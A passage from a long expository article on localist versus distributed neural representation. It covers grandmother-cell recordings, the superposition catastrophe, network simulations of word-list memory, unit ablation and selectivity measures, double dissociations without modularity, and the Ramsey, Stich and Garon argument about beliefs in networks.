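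Magyar later replaced the two groups with a smooth distribution of response rates, which also fits the data. In this distribution, nearly half the cells in the hippocampus respond to fewer than one thing in 10,000. Some of them could be grandmother cells, and others may respond to nothing, but the cells that experimenters notice are almost never among them. If a cell has responded to exactly one of 97 pictures, the distribution implies that it responds on average to about 0.7% of things, or 70 out of 10,000. The chance that its true rate is below one in 10,000 is about 1%, so the famous cells are very unlikely to be grandmother cells.

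These figures also depend on what counts as a concept. Magyar and Collins think a person may remember a million concepts if individual memories are included. At a rate of 0.06%, the number of concepts per cell multiplied by the number active at one time is about 600. If a picture of Aniston activates ten concepts, each cell represents about 60. For each cell to represent only one, the picture would have to activate about 600.

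### Plaut and McClelland's reply

Bowers wrote that the critical question is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", not whether it responds to more than one. Plaut and McClelland pointed out that he never defined "codes for". They took him to mean that one cell's connections store the knowledge about one thing, so they objected to his using recordings as evidence.

On this reading, Plaut and McClelland could make sense of one of Bowers's odder claims, that the model's letter layer doesn't represent words in a distributed way. His reason was that the letter pattern can't do what the word unit does. They replied that patterns at different stages needn't do the same job. The retina, for example, contains all the visual information needed to recognize an object, but can't recognize it alone.

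They also questioned what the selective cells were responding to. In 1992, Malcolm Young and Shigeru Yamane tested 850 cells in the temporal lobes of monkeys with pictures of 27 faces and found one cell that responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. That cell might have been responding to a feature that no other face in the set had. A localist would presumably say that the other 849 cells represent faces that weren't shown. Plaut and McClelland noted that the selective cell might also have responded to some of those faces.

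Plaut and McClelland thought Bowers was wrong to claim that distributed theories require dense codes. They argued that he had merged two properties: how many cells are active for one thing, and how unrelated the things that excite one cell are. For example, a cell in a rat's hippocampus can be active in only a few places, yet those places can be completely different in two very similar rooms. Plaut and McClelland let the learning procedure and the task determine both properties, as they had in their reply to Page.

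This answers Bowers's objection, but it also makes their approach harder to test. If dense and sparse codes are equally acceptable, recordings that show one or the other can't support the approach. They did cite supporting evidence from Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues, who had found that activity patterns of cells in monkeys' temporal lobes form clusters that match object categories, much as learned patterns in distributed networks do. But Page's network with one unit per face also gave similar responses to similar faces, so a localist layer could produce such clusters too.

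Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who had led the 2005 study, also replied to Bowers. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argue that localist and distributed codes lie on a continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data. They propose measuring how sparse a code is and expect the answer to differ between brain areas. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) object that sparseness and selectivity differ. Many cells could respond to Aniston and nothing else, so each cell could have a single meaning even when many are active. With a billion cells and 10,000 things, a strictly localist brain would have 100,000 cells for each thing. The estimate of five million cells counts against this arrangement only because it is 50 times too high.

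### Tulips and toast

Plaut and McClelland had asked Page when a localist network should add a unit. Their deepest objection to Bowers was similarly that a localist theory has to say what "one thing" is. This is easy for a grandmother but harder for a slice of toast, because a person meets each slice only once and recognizes it from experience with other slices. The theory could have one cell for toast in general, but people also distinguish kinds of bread, degrees of browning and whether there is Marmite on it. Wherever the theorist stops adding cells, some further distinction will matter in some situation. If each slice a person has eaten gets its own cell, many cells together recognize the next slice, and Plaut and McClelland would no longer call the representation localist.

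Bowers answered with McClelland's example of a tulip on his dining table. McClelland needs a cell for that tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and the tulip's particular look comes from cells at earlier stages of vision that are active at the same time.

Having cells stand for familiar classes rather than individuals deals with the charge that there are too few cells for everything a person meets. It also predicts that someone who learns to tell twenty varieties of tulip apart will acquire twenty new kinds of cell. But on this view a pattern over many cells represents the particular tulip, so the localist claim applies only to the last step, where the brain identifies something as a member of a familiar class. The psychologist Max Coltheart, commenting on Bowers's post, objected that a cell for a class isn't a grandmother cell, because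 a grandmother is an individual.

Bowers's threshold also needs a basis other than the theorist's choice. If a theorist may raise it until a cell's response to only one thing exceeds it, nearly any cell becomes a grandmother cell. Waydo and colleagues estimated a response rate of 1.2% when they counted responses above three standard deviations and 0.54% when they required five, and a stricter threshold would presumably lower the rate further. Ideally, the threshold would be set by the activity that makes the next group of cells respond.

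Plaut and McClelland describe Bowers's main goal as showing that the findings are compatible with localist models. *The Value of Failure in Science* objects that showing an idea is possible is too weak a standard for reviving it. This criticism is fair if Bowers meant to establish that grandmother cells exist, but it is weaker against his narrower point that neuroscience had given psychologists no good reason to dismiss localist models.

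### Four tests

Whether a cell represents X depends on what activates the cell and on what its activity causes, and each can be tested in two ways. The first two tests are whether the cell is active only for X and whether it is active for every example of X. The other two are whether the brain needs the cell to deal with X and whether later stages use its activity as a signal for X. Two units from earlier examples show that a unit can pass some of these tests and fail others.

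| Test | Word unit for "time" in the reading model | Wings unit, taken as a unit for bats |
|---|---|---|
| Active only for X | Yes, above a threshold | No, hawks activate it too |
| Active for every X | Yes | Yes |
| Needed for X | Yes | Yes, for the original echo unit |
| Later stages treat it as X | Yes | No, the echo unit also needs input from the fur unit |

**Active only for X.** The famous cells probably fail this test. Magyar and Collins report that the Aniston cell later responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. In the latest large study, *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 cells active enough to analyze, 155 distinguished between people; 53 responded to one celebrity and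 102 to several, 2.5 on average. Some of these are probably false positives, since the first of the two statistical criteria would on its own let through about 79 cells by chance.

Cao and colleagues then asked what the people who excited the same cell had in common. They used an artificial network trained to recognize faces to arrange the photographs by visual similarity. For 42 of the 102 cells, all the celebrities that excited the cell lay in the same region of this arrangement and shared features such as skin tone and eye shape. These cells responded about equally to familiar and unfamiliar people. In further experiments, a cell's region predicted its responses to new faces. A cell that responds to one celebrity out of 50 may therefore be responding to a kind of face that only one of the 50 has. Plaut and McClelland had raised the same possibility about Young and Yamane's cell.

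Appearance doesn't explain all of these responses. Cao and colleagues sorted 62 of the cells that responded to several people and found that 16 grouped people by appearance alone, 6 by association alone (such as being married to each other), 21 by both and 19 by neither. Facial features also can't explain why the Halle Berry cell responded to her written name.

A grandmother cell for X should be **active for every X**, and some cells do well on this test. The Halle Berry cell responded to photographs and a drawing of her, to her in costume, and to her name. But the Jennifer Aniston cell did not respond to her when Brad Pitt was beside her, and only eight of the 132 responsive cells responded both to pictures of a person or object and to its name. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, contrast the graded responses of cells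 in visual cortex with the selective responses of cells in the medial temporal lobe. They argue that the medial temporal lobe cells tend to leave out sensory detail, and that a full memory combines them with cells in the cortex that supply it. The cells that Cao and colleagues found show that not all of the medial temporal lobe leaves out sensory detail.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. The highly selective cells recorded there, such as the Aniston cell, are therefore probably not needed for seeing who is in a photograph, though they may be needed for remembering it later. This weakens Bowers's case considerably, because his theory concerns how people recognize faces, words and objects, and the most striking human cells are in this region. Bowers acknowledges that the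 Aniston cell is in the hippocampus, but cites recordings from monkeys as a sign that cells in visual cortex may also distinguish familiar individual objects.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind might not distinguish a localist code from a sparse distributed one. Suppose surgeons could silence every cell that responds to Aniston. With a localist code, the patient would stop recognizing her but still recognize everyone else. With a sparse distributed code in which each person activates a random 0.5% of the cells, the patient would also stop recognizing Aniston, but would lose only about 0.5% of the cells that respond to any other person and would probably notice no other change. The results would differ only for people whose representations share many cells with Aniston's, as Lisa Kudrow's might.

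Recordings of responses to pictures can't show that later stages treat a cell's activity as standing for X. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that an experimenter could in principle tell who is in a picture from very few cells, but the brain may use the same activity differently. Bruno Rossion and Jessica Taubert made a similar criticism of Chang and Tsao, arguing that researchers can sometimes read a face from cells that play no part in recognizing it. Bowers agreed with them, but the criticism applies equally to cells that seem to stand for one person.

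Magyar and Collins suggest that the Aniston cell might instead represent a memory of a particular episode of *Friends*, which would explain its response to Kudrow. Cells elsewhere would represent Aniston, and their activity would bring back the memory. They also consider a possibility that fits neither side's usual picture, which the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren called a "chunk assembly". In a chunk assembly, a small group of cells together represents Aniston, but no single cell represents her or any of her features, and each cell also belongs to other groups. In an experiment that used only a hundred pictures, a cell in such a group would look much like a grandmother cell. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out whether the cells that receive its signals respond to that one cell or only to the whole group.

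## Representing several things at once in a distributed code

When two chunk assemblies are active at once, the signals that other cells receive from them may not identify which two they are. Connectionists called this problem "superposition", but they also used the word for something they valued, storing many contents in the same units or weights.

### Storing many things in the same place

Tim van Gelder noticed that researchers had found distributed representations in many places and described them in as many ways. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he proposed that in all the clearest cases, a single state of the system represents many contents at once. As LibreTexts explains, he turned this into a definition in 1991. A representation is distributed if its contents are superposed, and two contents are superposed if the same resources represent both.

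In the onion network, for example, the weight from the ape unit is part of what the network stores about every ape. A hologram also qualifies. A printed page doesn't, because each word has its own place on the paper. A localist layer doesn't either, even if it has two units per animal.

Superposition comes in degrees. Some units may help represent every item and others only a few, and the amount of sharing depends on what one counts as a resource. The number of items a network can superpose is also limited. A Hopfield network, for example, uses all its weights to store each pattern as a stable state, and it can hold fewer than a fifth as many patterns as it has units.

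Michael Dawson, the psychologist who wrote the LibreTexts chapter, objects that the definition doesn't separate connectionist systems from symbolic ones. In a network like McClelland's model of the Jets and Sharks, the unit for "single" is part of the descriptions of many gang members, so those descriptions are superposed. But symbolic theories from the 1960s and 1970s also described concepts as sets of features that different concepts could share, so by this definition they used distributed representations too.

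The objection holds if sharing some parts is enough for superposition. It is weaker against the dissertation's wording, because a list of a bat's features describes only a bat, not many things at once. But that stricter wording also excludes some patterns that Hinton and colleagues called distributed. In the overlapping scheme for four animals, 1100 stands only for a bat. The stricter wording fits knowledge stored in weights much better than it fits a single activation pattern. Van Gelder became less sure of the approach. In *Distributed vs. local representation*, he wrote that it may be a mistake to define distribution by how contents correspond to resources, and that its essence may be some other property.

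### When "cat" and "dog" are active together

Weights can hold many facts because the current activation pattern determines which facts affect the output. If the activation pattern has to hold several items at once, the network needs some other way to separate them, or the pattern will be ambiguous. Christoph von der Malsburg discussed this problem, known as the superposition catastrophe, in *Am I thinking assemblies?* (1986).

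Suppose that a layer has one unit for each letter in each of three positions. The word "cat" switches on C in first position, A in second and T in third. The word "dog" switches on D, O and G. If both words are active, all six units are on, and the same six units would be on for any of these pairs:

- cat and dog
- cot and dag
- cag and dot
- cog and dat

Having the units add up their inputs instead of switching on doesn't help, because each letter occurs exactly once in every pair. If we don't know how many words there are, 193 different sets of strings fit. The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of words. If m three-letter words have no letters in common in any position, there are (m!)² ways to divide their letters into words, which is 4 for two words, 36 for three and about 25 million for seven.

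*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) traces the problem to an example Frank Rosenblatt gave in 1961. A network has one unit each for "triangle", "square", "top" and "bottom". If all four are on, there could be a triangle above a square or a square above a triangle.

Only some blends are ambiguous. In the overlapping scheme for four animals, a bat and a trout together switch on all four units, and so do a dog and a hawk, so an observer can't tell these two pairs apart. Each of the other four pairs leaves a different unit off, so an observer who knows that there are two animals can name them.

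Knowledge of which items are likely can also help. Someone who knows English would guess "cat and dog", because the other pairs contain strings that are rare or not words. This guess is wrong if the person heard "cag" and "dot". Bowers had raised this difficulty in 2002, noting that people can remember pairs of non-words, such as "blip" and "blap", that they have never heard before.

### A network that remembers lists of words

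Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, proposed that the superposition catastrophe helps explain why some brain cells are so selective. In an example from the University of Bristol's announcement of the study, one unit stands for Monica and another for Joey, so both can be on without ambiguity. The researchers wanted to know whether a network would learn this solution by itself.

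They adapted a model of short-term memory by Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut. The network receives a list of words one at a time. Its 200 hidden units receive each new word together with their own previous activations, so they build up a record of the list. After the last word, the network has to switch on one output unit for each word in the list, regardless of order.

All the words had three letters, with ten options for each position, and the researchers used 30 of the 1,000 possible words. They trained separate networks on lists of one, three, five or seven words, so a network trained on one-word lists never had to represent a blend of words.

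After training, they presented single words and recorded the hidden units' activations. A unit's selectivity was the gap between its activation for one word and its closest activation for any other word. For example, a unit that reached 0.8 for one word and at most 0.25 for the rest had a selectivity of 0.55. They called a unit localist if its selectivity was above 0.5.

Networks trained on single words had hardly any localist units. Longer lists produced more of them, as did greater overlap between the input patterns for different words. In the hardest condition, with seven-word lists and heavily overlapping inputs, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a unit selective for that word.

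The researchers then used 300 words, too many for each to have its own hidden unit. Some units became selective for letters. A unit for N, for example, responded more strongly to every word containing N than to any other word. Networks trained on single words had no such units, those trained on three words had about six, and those trained on five or seven had 28.

The letter units are harder to explain as a solution to the catastrophe. They show which letters have occurred, but not how the letters go together. A layer with a unit for each letter in each position confuses "cat and dog" with "cot and dag". The network must therefore have used something else to keep the words apart, and it often failed. It recalled 80% of the five-word lists but only 20% of the seven-word lists.

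### The cost of guessing familiar words

In their 2015 paper, Bowers and colleagues tested whether such a network could recall words it had not learned, a kind of generalization that connectionists usually credited to distributed representations. The new network had 30 output units, one for each letter in each position, and had to recall the words in order. The researchers trained it either on single words or on lists of up to nine words.

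| Training | Recall of new words | Hidden units selective for a letter (above 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81% | 0 |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100% | 0 |
| 30 words, in lists | almost none | 0 |
| 300 words, in lists | nearly as good as for familiar words | 33 |

The network trained on 30 words one at a time could recall most new words, so a vocabulary of that size was evidently enough to learn how letters combine. Bowers and colleagues concluded that the network trained on lists had learned to separate a blend by guessing the familiar words that fit it best, so it couldn't recall unfamiliar ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit the same blend for guessing to work. The network then developed letter units, which also worked for new words.

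They also tested whether the letter units appeared simply because the task was hard. They trained networks on single words and made the task harder by shrinking the hidden layer, eventually to ten units. The smallest network needed 10 million training trials, yet no unit's selectivity exceeded 0.5. The need to hold several words at once therefore seems to matter more than difficulty.

But the network in the third row of the table is a problem for the 2014 argument. It recalled lists of familiar words without any selective units, so such units aren't always necessary for handling blends.

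To find out what the selective units did, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested the network on all 1,000 words. Four of the 33 units were less active for their letter than for any other. Removing one of the other 29 made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words that contained that unit's letter and almost none of the words that didn't. So these units contributed to recalling particular letters.

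The less selective units, however, were more important on average. Averaging the published results for each unit gives a failure rate of 16% for the 14 units with a selectivity of at least 0.5, and 33% for the 15 less selective ones. Two units were selective for I. Removing the one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing I, while removing the one with a selectivity of 0.99 had no effect.

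Bowers and colleagues suggested that the first unit may have covered for the second. But then the second should also have covered for the first, and it didn't. A spare unit also can't explain the result for X, because only one unit was selective for X, with a score of 0.86, and the network recalled words containing X perfectly without it. Bowers and colleagues thought the network probably also had a distributed code for X.

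### Trained and untrained networks

Martin tried to reproduce the 2014 results in a doctoral thesis at Bristol, where Bowers worked. The task, the vocabularies and the number of hidden units were the same, but none of the trained networks had a unit with a selectivity above 0.5. Martin then counted units above 0.1 and compared them with those in networks that had received no training at all. These are the averages for the vocabulary of 30 words:

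| Starting weights | Words per list | Selective units after training | Selective units without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Small | 7 | 21.9 | 13.8 |
| Large | 1 | 40.4 | 35.3 |
| Large | 7 | 44.9 | 40.4 |

The size of the random starting weights affected selectivity more than training did. One untrained network had a unit with a selectivity of 0.498. The averages for trained networks are somewhat higher with longer lists, but Martin found no significant effect of list length. With only five networks in each condition, Martin could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as Bowers and colleagues had reported.

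Martin also tested long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, whose units have gates that control what they store and forget. These networks recalled 98% of seven-word lists from the vocabulary of 300. None of their units reached a selectivity of 0.1 for a word, and none responded more strongly to all the words with a particular letter than to all the words without it. This result is the best evidence that a network can hold many words without selective units. However, Martin measured only the units' output to the rest of the network, not their internal memory.

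Martin couldn't get networks to learn with the original training settings and had to change them, so these experiments don't show that the 2014 results were wrong. Both sets of results could be right if selective units are one of several solutions and training details affect which one a network finds.

The thesis also casts doubt on calling such units detectors. Bowers and colleagues had recorded responses to single words, which shows only how a unit responds to the first word of a list. Martin recorded at every position and found that, in networks with ordinary units and the smaller vocabulary, only about a third of the selective units stayed selective for the same thing throughout the list.

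### Measuring selectivity and removing units

How selective a unit appears also depends on the measure. Suppose an experimenter shows a network 100 pictures of dogs and 900 of other things, and one unit has an activation of 1 for ten of the dogs and 0 for the other 990 pictures. The four measures Martin used would give this unit very different scores.

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
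| Class-conditional mean | Difference between the average activations for dogs and for other things, divided by their sum | 1 |
| Precision | Share of dogs among the pictures that activate the unit most | 1 |
| Maximum informedness | At the best threshold, share of dogs above it minus share of other things above it | 0.1 |
| Bowers's measure | Lowest activation for a dog minus highest activation for anything else | 0 |

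By the first two measures this is a perfect dog unit, although it misses 90% of the dogs. Researchers who disagree about whether a network has selective units may simply be using different measures.

Martin then removed units from a small network that sorted pictures into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Most removals barely changed its overall accuracy, but removing one unit made the network misclassify 77% of the pictures in one class that it had previously classified correctly. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less. This may partly be because the units in the last layer were the most selective and by far the most numerous, so each contributed little. But selectivity was also a poor guide to a unit's effect on particular classes, since the class whose accuracy fell most when a unit was removed was rarely the one for which that unit was most selective.

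In experiments with artificial data, Martin also confirmed Plaut and McClelland's expectation that arbitrary pairings lead to sparser patterns. But the units were more selective for a class when its members were similar, so a sparser code did not mean more selective units.

### Modules, timing and sparse codes

A network can avoid the superposition catastrophe by giving each item its own group of units. If one group represents the first word and another represents the second, the patterns for "cat" and "dog" can't mix. But as in NETtalk, what the network learns in one group doesn't carry over to the other. Tensor products instead bind items to roles within a single group of units, but they need more units for each item.

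A second solution separates the words in time. The units for "cat" fire together, then those for "dog", then those for "cat" again. Only one word's letters are active at any moment, so the layer never contains a blend. But the network must keep each group in step, which is difficult if the group's units are far apart and have to hold the words for several seconds. Bowers and colleagues note that no one had applied such a model to recalling lists. They also describe models that store a list in the weights and reactivate one word at a time. In their view, all of these methods avoid the superposition problem rather than solve it.

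Sparse codes do allow several patterns to be active together. Suppose that each of 300 words switches on a random set of k units out of 200, and that the network recognizes a word if all its units are on. When seven words are active, the chance that any given unit is on is 1 − (1 − k/200)^7. The chance that all the units of an absent word happen to be on is therefore about

[1 − (1 − k/200)^7]^k

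| Units per word (k) | Average number of words that use each unit | Absent words recognized by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 134 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 10 |

A dense code fails badly, but using 40 units per word prevents nearly all mistakes, even though each unit helps represent about 60 words. In the 2015 networks, about 28 to 40 hidden units (14% to 20%) were strongly active for a word. So in principle, a network of this size could hold seven words from a vocabulary of 300 without any unit that stands for a word or a letter. This calculation ignores noise and assumes that the network can learn suitable patterns.

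A random code has no pattern for a new word such as "dag" until the network learns one. A letter code has one immediately because it reuses the parts of old words, but this reuse is also why it confuses "cat and dog" with "cot and dag".

### Items that have never occurred together

People can think of an apple and a car together even if they have never seen the two side by side. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani define superposition in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition* as the ability to hold in mind several concepts learned separately. Bowers and colleagues' networks and Martin's can recall lists, but this recall doesn't meet the definition because the networks were trained on lists.

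Max Garagnani criticizes standard networks, arguing that backpropagation spreads each correction over many weights, so different items end up as overlapping patterns on the same units. A blend of two such patterns could also have come from many other pairs. For instance, a green apple and a yellow pear might produce the same pattern as a yellow apple and a green pear.

The fruit example is a real problem, but overlap alone doesn't make a blend ambiguous. Endless combinations of patterns might add up to the same total, but only the items the network has learned are candidates. The patterns in the table's sparse code overlap, yet the code still identifies the seven words almost every time. Bowers and colleagues also found that backpropagation can produce selective units.

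Garagnani's alternative is a network of six areas with sparse connections and a learning rule modeled on the brain. Connections strengthen between cells that are active together and weaken between cells that are active at different times. After training on 12 items separately, the network had a group of cells for each, and any two groups shared less than 5% of their cells on average. In a demonstration, one group stayed active while an input switched on a second, and the two remained distinct. But the second group faded when its input stopped, so the network did not hold both items in memory unaided. Because the groups share few cells, what the network learns about one item will also carry over less to similar ones.

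Most of these experiments used a few hundred units and artificial words. Studies of larger networks trained on real text, which Martin reviews, give mixed results. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found a few units in a language model that tracked whether a subject was singular or plural. Removing them damaged the model's grammar when other nouns came between the subject and its verb, but not in short sentences. This fits the idea that a network uses selective units when it has to keep information separate for longer. But another network had a single unit that predicted whether a product review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and removing it made little difference. Random groups of 100 other units were usually better predictors.

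## Did distributed coding defeat localization or relocate it?

Removing a unit from a network often does less harm than the unit's responses would suggest, as happened with the unit that predicted whether product reviews were positive. This may be because the contents of a distributed network have no location, or because they are located somewhere other than in single units. People argued for both explanations in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and disagreed partly because they meant different things by location.

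To localize a function or a content is to assign it to an identifiable part of a system. In a network, that part could be any of these:

| Part | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A module (a group of units with one job) | NETtalk's separate pool of units for each letter position | Damage the group and see which abilities suffer |
| A single unit | The wings unit in the code for four animals | Remove the unit |
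| A region or direction of activation space | The pattern for John within "John loves Mary" | Compare the patterns for many inputs, or shift the activations along the direction |
| A set of weights | The weight from the bat unit to the echo unit in a localist network | Change only those weights and see whether only one fact changes |

A network can have some of these and lack others. For example, the onion network has a separate unit for chimpanzees, but it stores the fact that they like onions partly in a weight that also affects its answer for gorillas.

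### Modules with distributed patterns inside

By the 1980s, plenty of evidence showed that damage to particular brain areas impairs particular abilities. Hinton and colleagues held that distributed representation was compatible with this evidence, and that people who saw a conflict were confused. They described their codes as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A brain needs separate modules for mental images and sentences because it has to represent both at the same time, but two mental images can be alternative patterns over the units of one module.

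The same reasoning applies within a single fact. If "chimpanzees" and "onions" were alternative patterns over the same units, a network would have trouble representing both at once, as it must to represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions. Hinton and colleagues therefore used one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for whatever they like. In their words, "what is localized is the role", and either group can hold the pattern for any item.

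As a result, the network represents chimpanzees with one pattern when they like something and a different pattern, on different units, when something likes them. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, admitted that this looks wasteful and that the network needs some further way to recognize both patterns as chimpanzees. But he thought that separate patterns make retrieval easier. For example, someone filling the gap in "c-ip" wants words that begin with C, not every word that contains a C.

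So these connectionists kept localization in modules. They gave it up for weights and, at least where whole concepts are concerned, for single units.

### Selective damage without a matching module

Neuropsychologists often infer modules from the effects of brain damage. One patient who has lost ability A but kept ability B is weak evidence for separate modules, because A may just be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that allows walking but not running, because running demands more of the same knee. If another patient has lost B but kept A, a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. Many researchers have taken such a pair, called a double dissociation, as strong evidence that A and B depend on separate modules.

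The inference usually assumes that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before. Farah criticized this "locality" assumption in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994), using networks whose parts constantly influence each other.

The assumption can fail in a localist network too. In the earlier reading example, the FAST unit wins and drives the FIST unit down to 0. If we delete the FAST unit and run the network again, the FIST unit reaches 1 instead, even though we didn't change the FIST unit itself. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on Farah's article, argues that rejecting the assumption doesn't require accepting distributed representation.

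One of Farah's three examples came from Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*. Some patients with brain damage know much less about living things than about objects such as tools. One might infer that the brain has a separate store for each category. Farah and McClelland's network instead had one group of units for what things look like and another for what they do or are for. When volunteers marked up dictionary definitions, they found 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one in the definitions of living things, but only 1.4 in those of nonliving things. If a person's knowledge divides in the same proportions, losing half of either group of units would have these effects:

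| Damage | Knowledge of living things lost | Knowledge of nonliving things lost |
|---|---|---|
| Half the visual units | 44% | 29% |
| Half the functional units | 6% | 21% |

Damage to either group of units mainly affected one category, although neither group was dedicated to a category. Interaction between the groups strengthened this effect. The functional units had relied on support from the visual units, so damage to the visual units also impaired the network's functional knowledge of living things.

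This network still has modules. Someone who inferred from its deficits that it had a module for living things would be right that damage to one part of the network caused the deficits, but wrong about what that part does. Farah's other examples concerned attention and face recognition. Some patients who can't recognize faces still learn the correct name for a face faster than an incorrect one, which had suggested separate systems for conscious and unconscious recognition. A network with only one system for recognizing faces behaved the same way after damage.

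Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) went further by examining a network that had no separate stores for concrete and abstract words, even though damage could affect the two differently. The patient CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while the patient PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The network, which comes from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993), turned spellings into meanings. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pushed an approximate meaning toward a correct one. This process helped concrete words more because they had more features of meaning than abstract words.

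Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, with 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to each other. They trained ten of these networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each network, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. This gave them 100 simulated patients for each kind and level of damage.

| Damaged connections | Plaut's network | Malharin and colleagues' network |
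|---|---|---|
| From the spelling units | Usually worse on abstract words, sometimes on concrete ones | Usually worse on abstract words, sometimes on concrete ones |
| Those that refine the meaning | Usually worse on concrete words, sometimes on abstract ones | Worse on concrete words only |

In both networks, random damage to a single set of connections can produce a double dissociation, so patients with opposite deficits could have been injured in the same place.

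The frequency of the unusual cases matters. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a similar result in a network with a single mechanism and attributes it to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose one kind of damage makes abstract words harder than concrete ones by one standard deviation on average. About 16 of 100 patients would still find concrete words harder. If researchers publish only the most striking cases, they can find both patterns even if there aren't two modules. Plaut also warned about single-patient studies, because lesions of the same size had varied effects.

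But the averages depend on where the damage is. Malharin and colleagues conclude that their network developed a division of labor and was partly modular, although nobody had designed it to treat the two kinds of words differently. So these experiments count against one way of finding modules, not against all specialization. *Commentary on Thomas* similarly objects to inferring one module per category when the experimenter chose the categories.

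Plaut (1994), in *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, had already disagreed with Farah about which assumption distributed models challenge. The strong modularity hypothesis is that the mind consists of sealed-off components, each dedicated to one function. Bischof (1997), in *Locality, modularity, and computational neural networks*, objected that people had often treated locality and modularity as the same thing, and defended a "weak" modularity.

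In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treated connectionist networks as a limit case for two strategies that scientists commonly use to explain a system. Decomposition divides the system's activity into simpler tasks, and localization assigns each task to a part. These strategies work well if the parts interact weakly enough to be studied separately. But a network may perform a task even though none of its units performs a recognizable step of it, so the explanation has to rely on how the units are connected. This is a serious problem for localizing tasks in units, but less of one for localizing them in modules, since a network can contain groups of units with different jobs even if nobody can divide up the work inside a group.

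### A network with sixteen beliefs, or none

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if certain connectionist models of memory are right, then so is eliminativism, the view that there are no such things as beliefs. They didn't argue that the models are right, and they noted that anyone who finds eliminativism absurd can use their argument against connectionism instead.

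Ramsey and colleagues started from the claim that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and effects. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Clouseau may have relied on either belief or both, and we normally assume that there is a fact about which he used. They called these assumptions propositional modularity.

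They then trained a network, Network A, to judge 16 statements true or false, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs". It had 16 input units (half for the animal and half for the property), four hidden units and one output unit. After training, the output was above 0.9 for the ten true statements and below 0.1 for the six false ones. The network also judged correctly that cats have legs and don't have scales, neither of which was in the training set.

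Network A has 73 weights and biases (adjustable thresholds). Its answer to "dogs have fur" uses 41 of them, which also help with other statements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no distinct part or state of the network represents any one statement, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular belief played a role in a particular answer. They also trained a Network B on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and no identifiable part of it held the new statement. In their view, the networks that store the information that dogs have fur share no feature that connectionist theory can describe, whereas in everyday psychology the people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group.

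The argument applies only to models that have widely distributed weights and hidden units with no clear meaning, and that are offered as alternatives to symbolic theories of the mind rather than implementations of them. The last condition excludes the position of Hinton and colleagues, who offered distributed codes as an implementation, but Smolensky's position meets it.

Network A is also easier to understand than it looks. In the codes that Ramsey and colleagues list, each property of dogs or cats activates at least four property units, and each property of fish activates fewer than four. Two hidden units can therefore classify all the statements as true or false. A "mammal unit" counts the active property units, subtracts 4 if the animal is a fish, and switches on if the total is above 3. A "fish unit" starts with 4 for a fish and 0 for any other animal, subtracts the number of active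 property units, and switches on if the total is above 0.5. The answer is "true" if either unit is on.

| Statement | Active property units | Mammal unit's total | Fish unit's total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 4 | 4 (on) | −4 | True |
| Dogs have scales | 2 | 2 | −2 | False |
| Fish have scales | 2 | −2 | 2 (on) | True |
| Fish have legs | 4 | 0 | 0 | False |
| Fish have eggs | 3 | −1 | 1 (on) | True |

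This network judges all 17 statements and the two new ones about cats correctly. Like Network A, it has no separate state for the belief that dogs have fur, yet we know exactly what each of its units does. It lacks separate beliefs because the statements all follow one rule, not because its units are unreadable. The trained network may well have found a different solution. Regularity also isn't the only thing that can prevent separate storage, since Hinton and colleagues' network shared its units among words even though it linked spellings to random meanings.

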